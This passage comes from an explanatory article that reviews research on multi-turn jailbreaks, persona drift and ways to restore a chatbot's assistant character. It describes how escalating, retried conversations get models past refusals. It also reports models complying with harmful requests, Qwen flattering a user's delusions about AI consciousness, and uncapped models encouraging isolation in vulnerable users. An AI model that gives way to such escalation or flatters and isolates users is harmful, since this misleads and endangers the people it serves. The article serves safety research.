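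The decline also isn't necessarily specific to safety. *EUDAIMONIA* cites Laban and colleagues' finding that models' task performance drops by 39 per cent on average when the instructions arrive over several turns. A model that handles long conversations badly may lose track of its reasons for refusing, just as it loses track of other things.

### More attempts

A chatbot with a fixed chance p of giving way to each attempt will give way at least once in n attempts with probability

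1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

This rises towards 1 as the attempts add up, although nothing about the chatbot has changed.

The result for the hardened Llama is about what this formula predicts. Bullwinkel and colleagues allowed their program up to ten turns and ten "backtracks", in which it withdrew a message and tried another. Twenty independent attempts, each with a 3.8 per cent chance of success, would succeed at least once 54 per cent of the time, and they measured 54.2 per cent. The match is partly luck, because the 3.8 per cent comes from a separate study with different methods, and most messages in an escalating conversation don't ask for the forbidden content. Still, repeated attempts could produce a gap this large without any change in the model.

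*Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) argues that success over many turns resembles success from repeated single-turn attempts. *MT-JailBench* (2026) similarly warns that one method may do better than another because of better messages, better decisions about when to retry or change direction, or just a larger search budget.

In the medical conversations, 26.4 per cent of first turns produced an unsafe reply. Three independent attempts at that rate would produce at least one unsafe reply 60 per cent of the time, and the actual figure was 72 per cent. Repetition could therefore account for much of the total, but this comparison overstates its effect because attempts on the same scenario aren't independent. A model that has refused once to discuss an infant's fever is likely to refuse again.

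The number of attempts can't explain why the share of unsafe replies *per turn* rises. In Salmani and Lewis's conversations, each reply counted once, and later replies were still worse than early ones. Extra turns also don't always make a model more likely to comply. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a harmless earlier turn lowered compliance in all nine commercial models it tested. The content of the earlier turns must therefore matter as well as their number.

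### How the request looks in context

Bullwinkel and colleagues studied how context changes a model's internal representation of a harmful answer. They built a small classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful from harmless answers using the model's internal activity. They trained it on 2,400 examples of each kind, all from single-request exchanges, and it correctly classified more than 99 per cent of the activity in unseen examples.

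They then took five escalating conversations that had succeeded and applied the probe to the final, harmful reply. They kept the wording of this reply fixed and varied how many of the preceding turns they included in the model's context. The more turns they included, the smaller the share of the reply that the probe classified as harmful, and the biggest drop usually came with the first added turn. When they replaced the conversation with a blunt version of the request, the share rose again.

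This is better explained by the new context making the request look harmless than by a change of character. If a villain character had taken over, it should be willing to give an answer that the network still represents as harmful. Here the network represented the answer as mostly harmless, as we would expect if the usual assistant were still speaking and had misjudged the situation. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) had reported a related effect in other kinds of jailbreak, where the effective ones noticeably lowered the network's representation of how harmful a request was.

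However, five conversations are a small sample. As Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge, the probe was also not trained on conversations with several turns, so it may have been responding to some other difference between long and short exchanges.

A harmless context doesn't disguise an openly harmful request. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a defence that uses an internal signal to detect when a model should refuse. The signal fired for 93.0 per cent of harmful requests on their own, and for 89.5 per cent when a harmless exchange on the same topic came first. But the large drop that Bullwinkel and colleagues measured involved final requests that contained little explicit harm by themselves. The drop therefore seems to depend on both the user's wording and the context.

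Wording also mattered greatly in the medical conversations. Among those with a safe first reply, the second reply was unsafe in 22 per cent of cases when the user asked about getting medicine from a pharmacy, and in 80 per cent with the most effective framing. The user's plan was the same in both cases, and the model had not yet conceded anything, so an earlier deviation could not have brought out an opposite character.

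### Consistency with earlier replies

Those conversations are also a problem for the idea that models give way to stay consistent with themselves. After a safe first reply, consistency would favour another safe reply, but 54 per cent of second replies were unsafe. Consistency can't explain why a model first gives way, though it might explain why the model continues to do so afterwards.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* studies users who ask for something, are refused, and then ask for less. Whether the smaller request succeeded depended on how much the refusal had ruled out, which the paper interprets as the model staying consistent with its last reply. If that is right, a broadly worded refusal protects the model on later turns, so consistency can help preserve the assistant character as well as undermine it.

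Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether a model's earlier replies influence it more because they are marked as its own. They presented the whole history as a single user message, so that nothing marked those replies as the model's. The probe's readings were nearly identical, and the model generally still gave the harmful answer. In a separate test, they hid the model's earlier replies but left the user's messages visible. This made the final reply register as more harmful in some conversations but had much less effect in others.

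The content of the earlier replies had some influence, but who appeared to have written them made little difference. This fits poorly with Nardo's account, in which a deviant line is evidence against the rule-follower because the chatbot said it. On that account, a sincere Bob shouldn't become less credible because Alice quotes somebody who loves croissants. The result also fits poorly with evidence that newer models can often recognise when someone else has written part of their record. Llama-3-8B is a small model from 2024, and a newer one might give a different result on the same test.

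### A test for a change of character

If a concession changes the chatbot's character, the chatbot should then comply more often with *unrelated* forbidden requests, not just those on the topic the user has been pressing. If the change is permanent, the effect should last through a long stretch of ordinary conversation. The table shows each explanation's predictions, compared with the same conversation without the concession.

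| Explanation | Unrelated forbidden request straight after the concession | Unrelated forbidden request after a neutral stretch |
|---|---|---|
| The character has changed for good | More compliance | Still more compliance |
| The model follows its earlier replies | Perhaps more compliance | The effect fades as ordinary replies build up |
| The request looked harmless in context | No change | No change |
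| The user had more attempts | No change | No change |

No published study appears to have measured both how readily a model shifts into breaking its rules and how readily it shifts back. The closest, *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), found that models from 2023 and 2024 sometimes answered unrelated harmful questions immediately after a first jailbreak attempt. Without the rate for the same questions in a fresh conversation, we can't tell how much of this the first attempt caused. The study also didn't include a stretch of neutral conversation between the attempt and the later questions.

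Indirect evidence suggests the effect is weak. Simhi and colleagues found that refusal carried over almost not at all between successive unrelated questions, although their conversations contained no sustained pressure. Against the hardened Llama, the program's success rate ranged from 7 to 94 per cent across ten harmful requests. If escalation generally brought out a character with no scruples, we might expect the request to matter less. Lu and colleagues put a model into a role before making a harmful request. Their experiment comes closer to testing character itself and belongs with the evidence on persona drift.

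If a model normally complied with 10 per cent of the unrelated requests, the missing experiment would need only about 200 conversations with a concession and 200 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 20 per cent. Making the two groups comparable is harder, because a model that concedes on its own was probably already more willing to comply in that conversation. Researchers could avoid this by using two copies of the same conversation and replacing the concession with a refusal in one of them. But then one of the two replies would not be the model's own, and it might have less effect if the model detected this.

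## Does the assistant drift away and return without being pushed?

The users in those escalating conversations all wanted something the chatbot should have refused. Most users don't, but a chatbot's character may still change gradually as they talk to it, which researchers call persona drift. If claim (c) applied to drift, a chatbot could permanently lose its assistant character when an ordinary chat moved onto certain subjects, even if no one was attacking it.

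### Finding a direction for the assistant

The most detailed measurements come from Lu and colleagues, who looked for the assistant character inside three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used a Claude model to help draw up a list of 275 roles, from *consultant* and *debugger* to *ghost* and *leviathan*, and five prompts to bring out each one. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 answers per role. The researchers then used another model to remove answers in which the role hadn't been adopted.

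While a network writes an answer, its activity at any layer is a long list of numbers. Lu and colleagues averaged these lists over the remaining answers for each role, then did the same for answers that the model gave as itself. Their "Assistant Axis" is the difference between two averages:

axis = average activity as the assistant − average activity across all fully played roles.

During a conversation, they measure how far the model's activity extends in this direction. A high value means the activity resembles the usual assistant's, and a low value means it resembles the average of the other roles.

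Any two averages have a difference, so the definition alone doesn't show that the axis matters. But the main dimension along which the roles differ pointed in a similar direction in all three models, with evaluators and consultants near one end and bards and ghosts near the other. The usual assistant was almost at the edge of this dimension, but well inside the range on the other main dimensions. When the researchers pushed the activity along the axis away from the assistant, the models more often gave themselves human names or life stories. When they pushed it towards the assistant, jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona, which normally worked 65 to 89 per cent of the time, became much less effective.

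The far end of the axis is an average of hundreds of characters, so a low value shows that the model has moved away from the assistant but not which character it is now playing. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction only as a measuring scale and warns against treating it as the one true direction for the assistant.

### Which conversations drift

Lu and colleagues then had a second model play the user in four kinds of conversation: help with code, help with writing, therapy-like talk, and philosophical discussion about AI. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, each up to 15 turns long, and repeated the experiment with three different models as the user.

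In coding and writing conversations, all three assistants moved only slightly and stayed within their normal range, though Gemma drifted somewhat in writing, probably because users asked for particular creative voices. In therapy-like conversations and discussions about AI, all three drifted away from the assistant character, whichever model played the user. Llama drifted most when the subject was AI.

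Similarly, replies stayed close to the assistant character when the user asked for practical instructions, technical explanations or edits. They moved away from it when the user revealed emotional distress, asked the model to reflect on its own workings, or demanded to know what its experience was like.

In one conversation about AI consciousness, Qwen first said it was not aware in the way the user was. The user kept insisting there was more to it, and Qwen eventually called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", even though the user had mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen's position on the axis fell gradually and stayed low. The failure was harmful, but Qwen didn't change abruptly after a single deviant line, and the character that emerged was more an admirer than an enemy.

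These conversations involved some pushing. The simulated users had instructions to behave naturally, but their stated purpose was "evoking interesting persona behavior". Real users might cause less drift, or more if they are in real distress.

### Does it matter where the model was before?

To find out what moves a model along the axis, Lu and colleagues converted about 15,000 user messages into lists of numbers that capture their meaning. They used these to predict where the next reply would land on the axis and, separately, how far it would be from the previous reply. The predictions accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in distance from the previous reply (R² of 0.10).

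They conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest user message, not on its previous position. If so, (c) is false for drift, because a suitable message would bring the assistant straight back. But they add that the user's message itself depends on the conversation so far, and this caveat is more serious than it sounds.

If a model had no memory, its position would depend only on the latest message. If successive messages were also unrelated, the change in position from one message to the next would be the difference between two independent positions, so it would have twice the variance of a single position. The latest message would explain the same amount of variance in the change as in the position, so its share would be half as large. An R² of 0.65 for the position would therefore mean about 0.33 for the change, much higher than the measured 0.10. Real messages resemble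 the ones before them, which lowers the expected figure.

Suppose a model's position never changes after the first turn, apart from random variation. If a grieving user keeps writing about grief, we can still tell from each message what kind of conversation it is, and so roughly where the model is. But we can't predict the random variation from the messages, so R² for the change in position is close to 0. The first three rows of the table are worked examples.

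| What determines the model's position | R² for position | R² for change |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest message, with successive messages unrelated | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Only the latest message, with successive messages similar (correlation 0.56) | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Only the first turn, permanently | 0.65 | about 0 |
| Measured by Lu and colleagues | 0.53–0.77 | 0.10 |

The measured figures are close to what we would expect from either a model with no memory or one that never recovers. Researchers could distinguish the two by predicting the model's position from both the latest message and its previous position, or by sending the same message after different conversation histories.

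*Reset Is Not Recovery* takes the second approach in the multiple-choice tests described earlier. On one set of questions, even after the user asked it to ignore the false claims, the small model Mistral-7B gave the false answer a probability 0.66 higher than in a fresh conversation. On another set, the difference was 0.25 for Mistral-7B and small for two Qwen models. The latest message doesn't always erase the effect of earlier ones, at least on questions of fact.

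### A return without a reminder

One of Lu and colleagues' case studies is better evidence about permanence than the regression. The user first told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. Qwen's position on the axis dropped, and it gave unethical information when asked. The position fell further when the user asked about the broker's background, but rose when the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should research investments. After enough of these requests for explanations, the position returned to the assistant's normal range. The user then asked about obtaining a fake passport, and Qwen refused in half of the reruns.

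Nobody had reminded Qwen of its rules or asked it to drop the role. Lu and colleagues call this an "Assistant attractor", which reverses Nardo's use of the word. The return is also a problem for the two-character arithmetic, in which a reply that both characters would write leaves their odds unchanged. A crooked broker could also explain how to research shares, so those replies should have been weak evidence for the assistant, yet they were enough to bring Qwen's activity back.

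The return was partial, since Qwen still helped with the passport in the other half of the reruns. The passport request also differed from the earlier ones, and Qwen might have refused it just as often before the ordinary questions. To know how much those questions restored the assistant character, we would need to test the passport request both before and after them.

Lu and colleagues found that some writing conversations began far from the assistant and then moved closer, without any jailbreak. They measured this drift along the main dimension of difference between roles, not along the Assistant Axis.

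### A role, then a harmful request

Distance from the assistant matters for safety only if it affects what the model will do. To test this, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with ten innocuous questions to make 2,750 opening turns. They followed each opening with 440 harmful requests, one at a time, and recorded how often the model complied. The requests were unrelated to the opening question.

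The further an opening moved the model from the assistant, the more often the model complied with a harmful request on the next turn. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounts for roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation in compliance between openings. Openings that left the model at the assistant's end of the axis very rarely led to a harmful reply.

A change of character would predict this kind of spread to unrelated requests. It supports a version of (b), in which one turn can make the next more dangerous, even on a new subject. But the role the model had taken on also mattered. *Angel* and *demon* were about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon complied more often. Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the assistant character makes harmful traits possible but doesn't guarantee them. Nardo's theory depends on the stronger claim that a model that leaves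 the assistant character usually takes on the opposite one.

The experiment can't test (c), because the instruction to play the role was still in the context when the harmful request arrived. A model that keeps playing a demon one turn after a user asked for one is following instructions. Testing (c) would require a stretch of ordinary conversation before the harmful request, as in the information broker's case.

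### Drift that levels off

Fifteen turns is short for a coding agent session. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions between people and coding agents, the longest with 2,484 user turns. At various points in each session, they copied the context and used the copy to ask the model an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, so that the question couldn't disturb the session itself. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. A model in its usual character tends to reply that it has no preferences, while one that has drifted might answer "Python".

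In one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real text than after the filler, on a scale from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). This is compatible with the stability Lu and colleagues found in coding, because they measured the model while it was coding, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted it with a personal question. The drift is mild, since naming a favourite language breaks no important rule and the models still correctly identified themselves as AIs.

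Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 had already drifted a tenth of the way in, and the drift then declined slightly. If every turn carried a fixed risk of an irreversible change, we would expect the drift to grow over the session. The drift averaged only 0.17 points, and when Ding and colleagues had five different models do the scoring, the models disagreed about whether there was any. Drift also varied widely between models released by September 2026, from 1.2 points for Claude Opus 5 to 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and almost nothing for GPT-6.

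Shuffling the session's contents, or using a different session, produced about the same early and lasting shift. The drift therefore seems to depend on the kind of text in the context window, not on a particular event that permanently changed the model's behavior.

Ding and colleagues also tested the Assistant Axis by pushing Qwen 3 32B's activity back along it after a coding session had moved the model away from the assistant. The activity recovered, but the replies didn't become more assistant-like, and their scores fell slightly. They tried only four strengths at one layer, so a different intervention might have worked. Still, a return along the axis, like the information broker's, doesn't prove that the behaviour has returned.

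Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift generally settles at an equilibrium. They measured a different kind of drift, away from a goal or a set of instructions. In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage in a formal style while the user made increasingly informal requests. At each turn t, they calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence Dₜ between the model's predictions and those of GPT-4.1, which served as the standard of good behaviour. They then fitted a straight line to the changes:

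Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b × Dₜ.

If b is negative, the divergence D tends toward an equilibrium of −a / b, shrinking when it is above that value and growing when it is below. For Llama-3.1-70B, a was 15.5 and b was −1.05, so the equilibrium was about 14.8. Every b they estimated was negative, which they interpret as a restoring force. Reminding the models of the goal lowered the estimated equilibrium for GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-8B but raised it slightly for Llama-3.1-70B.

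However, a negative b is only weak evidence of a restoring force. If the divergence varies randomly around a fixed average, with each turn independent of the last, an unusually high value will usually be followed by a lower one. The fitted b is then −1, almost exactly the value for Llama-3.1-70B. A model that had flipped permanently and then varied randomly around its new level would also give −1. The runs also lasted only eight turns, so each line is fitted to very few points.

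The results are evidence against drift that grows without limit. But they don't show that the assistant returns, because drift would also level off after a permanent flip. Researchers would have to remove whatever caused the drift and see whether the assistant returns.

### Opinions that move

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, found larger changes, this time in models' opinions. They asked a model a question, let it debate or read, then asked the question again. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and whether to fulfil risky requests, GPT-5 changed 55 per cent of its stated answers and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 25 per cent. When another model used facts to persuade it, GPT-5 changed 73 per cent.

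A model's opinions can shift without anyone arguing with it. Grok 4 changed 27 per cent of its answers to political questions after reading long political texts. It changed only 11 per cent after doing its own research on the web, perhaps because research agents tend to collect short excerpts instead of whole books. Blacking out the sentences most relevant to a question didn't consistently reduce the change, so Geng and colleagues suspect that a text's overall framing matters more than its facts.

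They also tested behaviour by giving the models tasks in which each action implied an opinion. For example, choosing a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism. In the persuasion experiments, the models' stated opinions changed early and then settled, but their behaviour kept changing over the ten rounds. Researchers who measured only stated opinions could therefore conclude too soon that drift had stopped.

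These changes are large, but a changed opinion isn't necessarily a deviation from the assistant character. A sincere assistant may change its mind in response to a good argument, and some answers might have changed anyway if the researchers had asked twice. Reading generally moved the models' stated views towards the politics of the text, whether conservative or progressive, so the results don't suggest that views can move in only one direction. Geng and colleagues measured each change immediately afterwards, so they don't show how long it lasts or whether later conversation can reverse it.

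### Two models talking to each other

When two models talk without a human, each model's replies become the other's input, and small tendencies can build up. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, either between two copies of one model or between different models. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared where the conversations ended.

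Copies of the same model tended to end up with a recognisable style, whatever the topic. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself, Grok stayed argumentative, and Nvidia's Nemotron agreed intensely. The pattern remained when the researchers stopped assigning the models opposing sides, and when they repeated some of the debates. None of these styles looks like the opposite of the assistant.

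The same is true of the best-known case, which Ko and Geiping recount from a 2025 Anthropic report. In more than 90 per cent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the two moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanging symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy replies in a slightly more positive tone than the other's. If an assistant left to itself naturally settled into a hidden opposite character, we might have expected that character to appear here.

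One of Ko and Geiping's statistics is weak evidence that the models have distinct end states. They divide the average squared distance between a model's end points and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own end points, and take values above 1, which every model had, as a sign of separate regions. But the average squared distance between two groups of points equals the spread of the first group, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres. The ratio therefore can't fall below 1, and two completely overlapping groups with equal spread would score 2. The models scored between 1.5 and 4.1, so the differences in style and the repeated runs are better evidence.

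When Ko and Geiping had different models debate, each usually ended up closer to its partner's usual end state than it would have with a copy of itself. On average, Claude Haiku moved about 27 per cent of the way towards its partner's end state, and GPT-4.1 nano about 67 per cent. Because the partners were there from the first turn, the experiment shows that another speaker can keep a model from settling into its usual state, but not whether another speaker can pull it out after it has settled.

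## What brings the assistant character back?

Nardo argued that good behaviour after a flip can't bring the rule-follower back, because the opposite character could be faking it. That argument covers only the chatbot's own replies. People can also remind the chatbot of its rules, delete the lines where it broke them or change the network. A strong enough reminder should work if the rule-follower still has some weight, but would fail if that weight had fallen to exactly zero.

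### Reminders and ordinary requests

Ding and colleagues found that long coding sessions make many models more willing to talk about their own tastes, and they also tried to reverse the change. After the session, they inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens. One message told the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences. Another asked for a one-line computer command and gave an example. For comparison, they inserted exchanges with the same structure on unrelated topics. The table gives average scores for Claude Sonnet 5 over ten sessions, on the earlier scale from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like).

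| Text inserted | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Exchange about headings for notes | 1.90 |
| Exchange about converting units | 2.00 |
| Exchange about short numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Reminder and example | 2.91 |
| Reminder twice, before the session and just before the question | 2.99 |

The reminder raised the model's scores nearly to the top of the scale, and in a larger set of sessions, scores were still close to the top about 100 messages later. The unrelated exchanges also helped, so any brief, businesslike interruption could produce part of the recovery. This kind of drift was easy to reverse, however long the session had run.

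It is less clear that the reminder restored the *original* character. Some of the questions were about the model's preferences, and the reminder had practically supplied the answers by telling the model that it had none. In one session, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored higher after the reminder (3.00 on average) than after either meaningless filler (1.47) or real work (0.83). If the reminder had only brought back the old manner, the score would have been near 1.47.

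Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, tested when to remind a model of its persona and what to include in the reminder. They had four models play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. In 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, a panel of models scored the student's symptoms from 0 to 54 every four turns. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 as the student gradually stopped showing the symptoms.

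A two-sentence reminder to stay in character slowed the later part of this decline by 22 to 27 per cent, and repeating the whole description slowed it by 35 to 38 per cent. The best method, which slowed it by 87 per cent, used another model to compare the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and then write an instruction about the specific differences. Reminders sent only when the researchers measured drift did no better overall than reminders sent on a fixed schedule. None of the methods stopped the decline completely.

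Each message stayed in the context for only one reply. On the fixed schedule, scores rose by an average of 0.8 points over stretches when the model received the full description and fell by 5.2 points over stretches when it didn't. The 5.2-point drop includes the decline before the first reminder. The description seems to have helped maintain the student character only for about as long as it was in the context.

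These results concern an assigned character, and the student's symptoms may well have faded because the model was returning to its usual assistant character. Reminders of the assistant's own rules would reinforce the model's post-training, so they might work better, but Leins and colleagues didn't test this. The 87 per cent figure may also overstate how well the best method works, because the same list of symptoms was used to shape the instructions and to measure their success.

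Ordinary requests can also partly bring back the assistant character without any reminder, as Lu and colleagues found when Qwen was playing the crooked information broker.

### An agent called Paul

Developers often describe a chatbot's character in the system prompt, instructions that precede the conversation and that models learn to treat as more authoritative than ordinary messages. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) studied Paul, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 that had lost this description. One day in February 2026, the agent referred to Paul as somebody else and denied that it could message its user on the chat service Discord, even though the user was reading its messages there. When the user contradicted it, it sounded like Paul again.

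Fraile Navarro first suspected the "heartbeats", automatic messages that regularly prompted the agent to check for tasks. But 46 tests with Paul's description in place produced no failures, including one that replayed the incident word for word. The cause was a quirk in the program, which sent the description when a session started but left it out whenever the session resumed. The model could then still read its earlier conversations as Paul but no longer had the instruction to be him.

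In the main experiment, the agent failed in 37 of 40 sessions when the program sent the description only once, and in none of 20 when the program sent it on every turn. One heartbeat was as harmful as fifteen. However, losing the description wasn't enough by itself to cause failure. When the agent had just had a conversation with a human that included many details about Paul, it showed no confusion about him in any of 20 sessions.

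Putting the description back restored Paul in all ten sessions of one test. It also worked in five further sessions in which the agent had just treated Paul as somebody else. On the next turn, the agent spoke as Paul even though its out-of-character reply was still in its context, so that reply didn't prevent a return.

The user's own words were much less effective. The contradiction that had seemed to work in the original incident restored normal conversation in only 13 of 37 failed sessions, and even those apparent recoveries were misleading. When Fraile Navarro asked "who am I talking to right now?", only one of 18 apparently recovered agents answered as Paul, compared with all 17 that had the description throughout. (These figures use a scoring scheme that Fraile Navarro revised after the scorers disagreed. Under the original scheme they were 0 of 18 and 15 of 17.) In another test, where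 the user didn't address Paul by name, ten agents without the description chatted normally, but all ten then identified themselves as Claude.

A normal-sounding reply is therefore poor evidence that a character has returned. Sydney's advice about the rake raised the same problem. But the character in these replies was the ordinary assistant, not an opposite of Paul. It came back without the support that Paul needed from the system prompt or the recent conversation, as we would expect if post-training makes the assistant the default.

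Nardo's objection to good behaviour also doesn't apply to the system prompt, because the developer writes the prompt and a character in the conversation can't forge it. But a reminder may work elsewhere too. When Ding and colleagues moved their reminder from a recent message to the system prompt, the scores of four Claude models fell by only 0.15 to 0.43 points. Fraile Navarro's study covers one model family and one piece of software, and an agent that calls itself Paul doesn't necessarily have all of Paul's habits.

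### Deleting the deviant lines

The Bayesian account implies that deleting a deviant line can bring the assistant character back. The characters' weights depend only on the starting mixture and the text in the context window, so deleting the line also removes its likelihood ratio. In the worked example, a deviation on the first turn raises the opposite character's probability from 1 to 50 per cent. Deleting that line immediately returns the probability to 1 per cent, whereas leaving it in would require about 44 compliant replies to reach the same level. Deletion works even if the rule-following character never breaks a rule, because the model recalculates the weights from the remaining text.

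But any later text that carries the same evidence must also be deleted. If the chatbot in that example deviates on its first three turns, deleting one of the three lines still leaves the probability of the opposite character at 99 per cent. A user's complaint that the chatbot was rude is also evidence, and so is a summary that mentions the rudeness.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found something like a one-way flip in ordinary tasks, and concluded that models which take a wrong turn "get lost and do not recover". They had a simulated user reveal the instructions for each task a piece at a time. For example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions how many snowballs he needs and how fast they melt. Fifteen models averaged 90 per cent when they received everything at once,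 and 65 per cent when they received it in pieces. The models tended to guess the missing details, answer too early and then rely on their first answer.

This resembles (c), but a model relying too much on its own earlier text could explain it without a hidden character. The conversations also ended once the user had no more details to give, so a model whose last answer was wrong had no further chance to correct it. The lower scores therefore show that models often failed to recover before the conversation ended, but not that they were unable to recover. Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new conversation when one goes wrong.

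A complete restart discards useful work as well as mistakes. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the history a model needs, using real conversations and four models. When they replaced each of the model's earlier replies with a one-sentence summary, a judge model often rated the next answer as good as or better than the one written with the full replies. Quality fell slightly when they kept only the user's messages, and sharply when they deleted the whole history.

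In one example from Huang and colleagues, a user asked for code that used one method of mapping data and later asked to switch to another. The model copied a setting from its earlier code that didn't belong in the new version. Without its earlier reply in the context, it wrote correct code. The study was about the quality of answers, not character, but its results suggest that a developer could often remove a chatbot's hostile replies and keep the user's requests without making later answers much worse.

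*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a more selective repair, in which a program looks for the turn where a misunderstanding began. The program weighs the effort of checking that turn against the risks of keeping or removing it. The paper cites evidence that models struggle to correct themselves without help but can often fix an error when told where it is. This fits the result with the ADHD student, where the most specific corrections worked best.

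Shortening the record isn't enough by itself. Coding agents routinely summarise old text when their context window fills up. Ding and colleagues compared models before and after 169 such summaries, and the drift changed by only 0.03 points on average. A summary still describes a long coding session, so it may affect the model's manner in much the same way as the full text.

Starting a new conversation may not fully reset a chatbot, because some chatbots keep notes about their users and add them to later conversations. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) measured how stored notes change a model's written reasoning on questions without a checkable answer. Cues about the user's persona shifted the reasoning by roughly 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations, depending on the model. Further training reduced this shift but did not eliminate it.

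That experiment used single replies and notes about users, so it doesn't show that a badly behaved character can survive a restart. But in the Bayesian account, a note is evidence like any other text, so if the chatbot had recorded that a user enjoys its insults, it would start the next conversation with more weight on a character who insults people.

### Capping the network's activity

A developer with access to the inside of the network can leave the conversation alone and change how the model processes it. Lu and colleagues tried this with a method they call activation capping. As the model reads and writes, a program checks how far its internal activity extends towards the assistant end of the Assistant Axis. If the value is too low, the program raises it:

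h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here h is the activity at one layer, v is the direction of the axis (with length 1), ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose τ is 5. If the position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the program adds 3v to h, which raises the position to 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

Lu and colleagues set τ near the assistant's average position. They tested the method on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, using 1,100 prompts that each gave the model a harmful persona and then asked a harmful question. Capping cut the number of harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent. It caused no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But they chose this setting from many based on its results on the same prompts and tests, so it may do less well on new ones.

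Even with this cut, capping alone doesn't return a model to its usual level of safety. Without capping, the persona prompts drew harmful replies 65 to 89 per cent of the time across the three models in the study. A 60 per cent reduction would leave that rate at 26 to 35 per cent, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent for the same questions without a persona.

When Lu and colleagues replayed the information broker conversation with capping, Qwen still accepted the role but regained the assistant's restraint, refusing the unethical requests or suggesting ethical alternatives. This was roughly the reverse of what happened with Paul. In conversations with lonely or suicidal users, the capped models encouraged contact with other people, whereas the uncapped models had encouraged isolation.

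Capping was active from the first token in all these tests, so they show that it can prevent a departure from the assistant but don't test whether it can reverse one. To test (c), researchers would have to let the model deviate, keep its deviant replies in the context and only then switch the cap on. Ding and colleagues came closer with their push along the axis after a coding session. It failed to restore Qwen's replies, but they applied it at only one layer. Lu and colleagues found that capping was useful only when applied at several layers together, and they capped eight layers in the same model, all deeper than the one Ding and colleagues chose.

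Capping would also have no effect on a pretender whose internal activity matched the assistant's, because capping changes only activity below the threshold. Nobody knows whether such a pretender is possible. Lu and colleagues also doubt that a single direction captures everything about the assistant. They tested no frontier models and no models trained to reason at length before answering.

### Training models to recover

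Developers can also train a model in advance to recover if something goes wrong. This work builds on the 2024 finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training acts mainly on the first few words of an answer. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives an example from a set of web tasks in which every refusal by Llama-3.1-8B began with "I cannot". Training the model to act as an agent weakened this habit, and it carried out harmful tasks. When the researchers started its replies with a refusal phrase, it refused all the harmful web tasks again. This restored the behaviour, but the model may just have been finishing the sentence it was given.

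Qi and colleagues' remedy was to train models on answers that turn into refusals partway through. Later researchers developed it in several ways. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) describes a method that strengthens safety training throughout the answer, including in models that other training has damaged. Attackers who supplied the opening of the reply still succeeded 44.5 per cent of the time.

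Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, argue that most earlier methods taught models to recover from other people's mistakes. Some had the model imitate corrections from an expert model. Others, including a 2025 method called RECAP, used reinforcement learning but always started from a fixed collection of bad beginnings. Self-ReSET uses the model's own mistakes instead:

1. The model reasons about a request while a separate guard model checks each token.
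2. If the reasoning becomes unsafe, a program cuts it off at that point and stores the beginning.
3. The model later has to continue from the stored beginning, and earns a reward only if its final answer is safe.

The same training includes harmless requests, for which the model is rewarded only if it answers safely without refusing, so a model that refuses everything misses those rewards. The table gives the percentage of safe answers on two tests: WildJailbreak, a collection of manipulative prompts, and H-CoT, which supplies reasoning that gradually makes a harmful request seem less serious.

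| Test and model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 48% | 71% | 75% | 91% |
| WildJailbreak, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 49% | 88% | 93% | 95% |
| WildJailbreak, Qwen3-8B | 56% | 83% | 80% | 95% |
| H-CoT, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0% | 3% | 2% | 24% |
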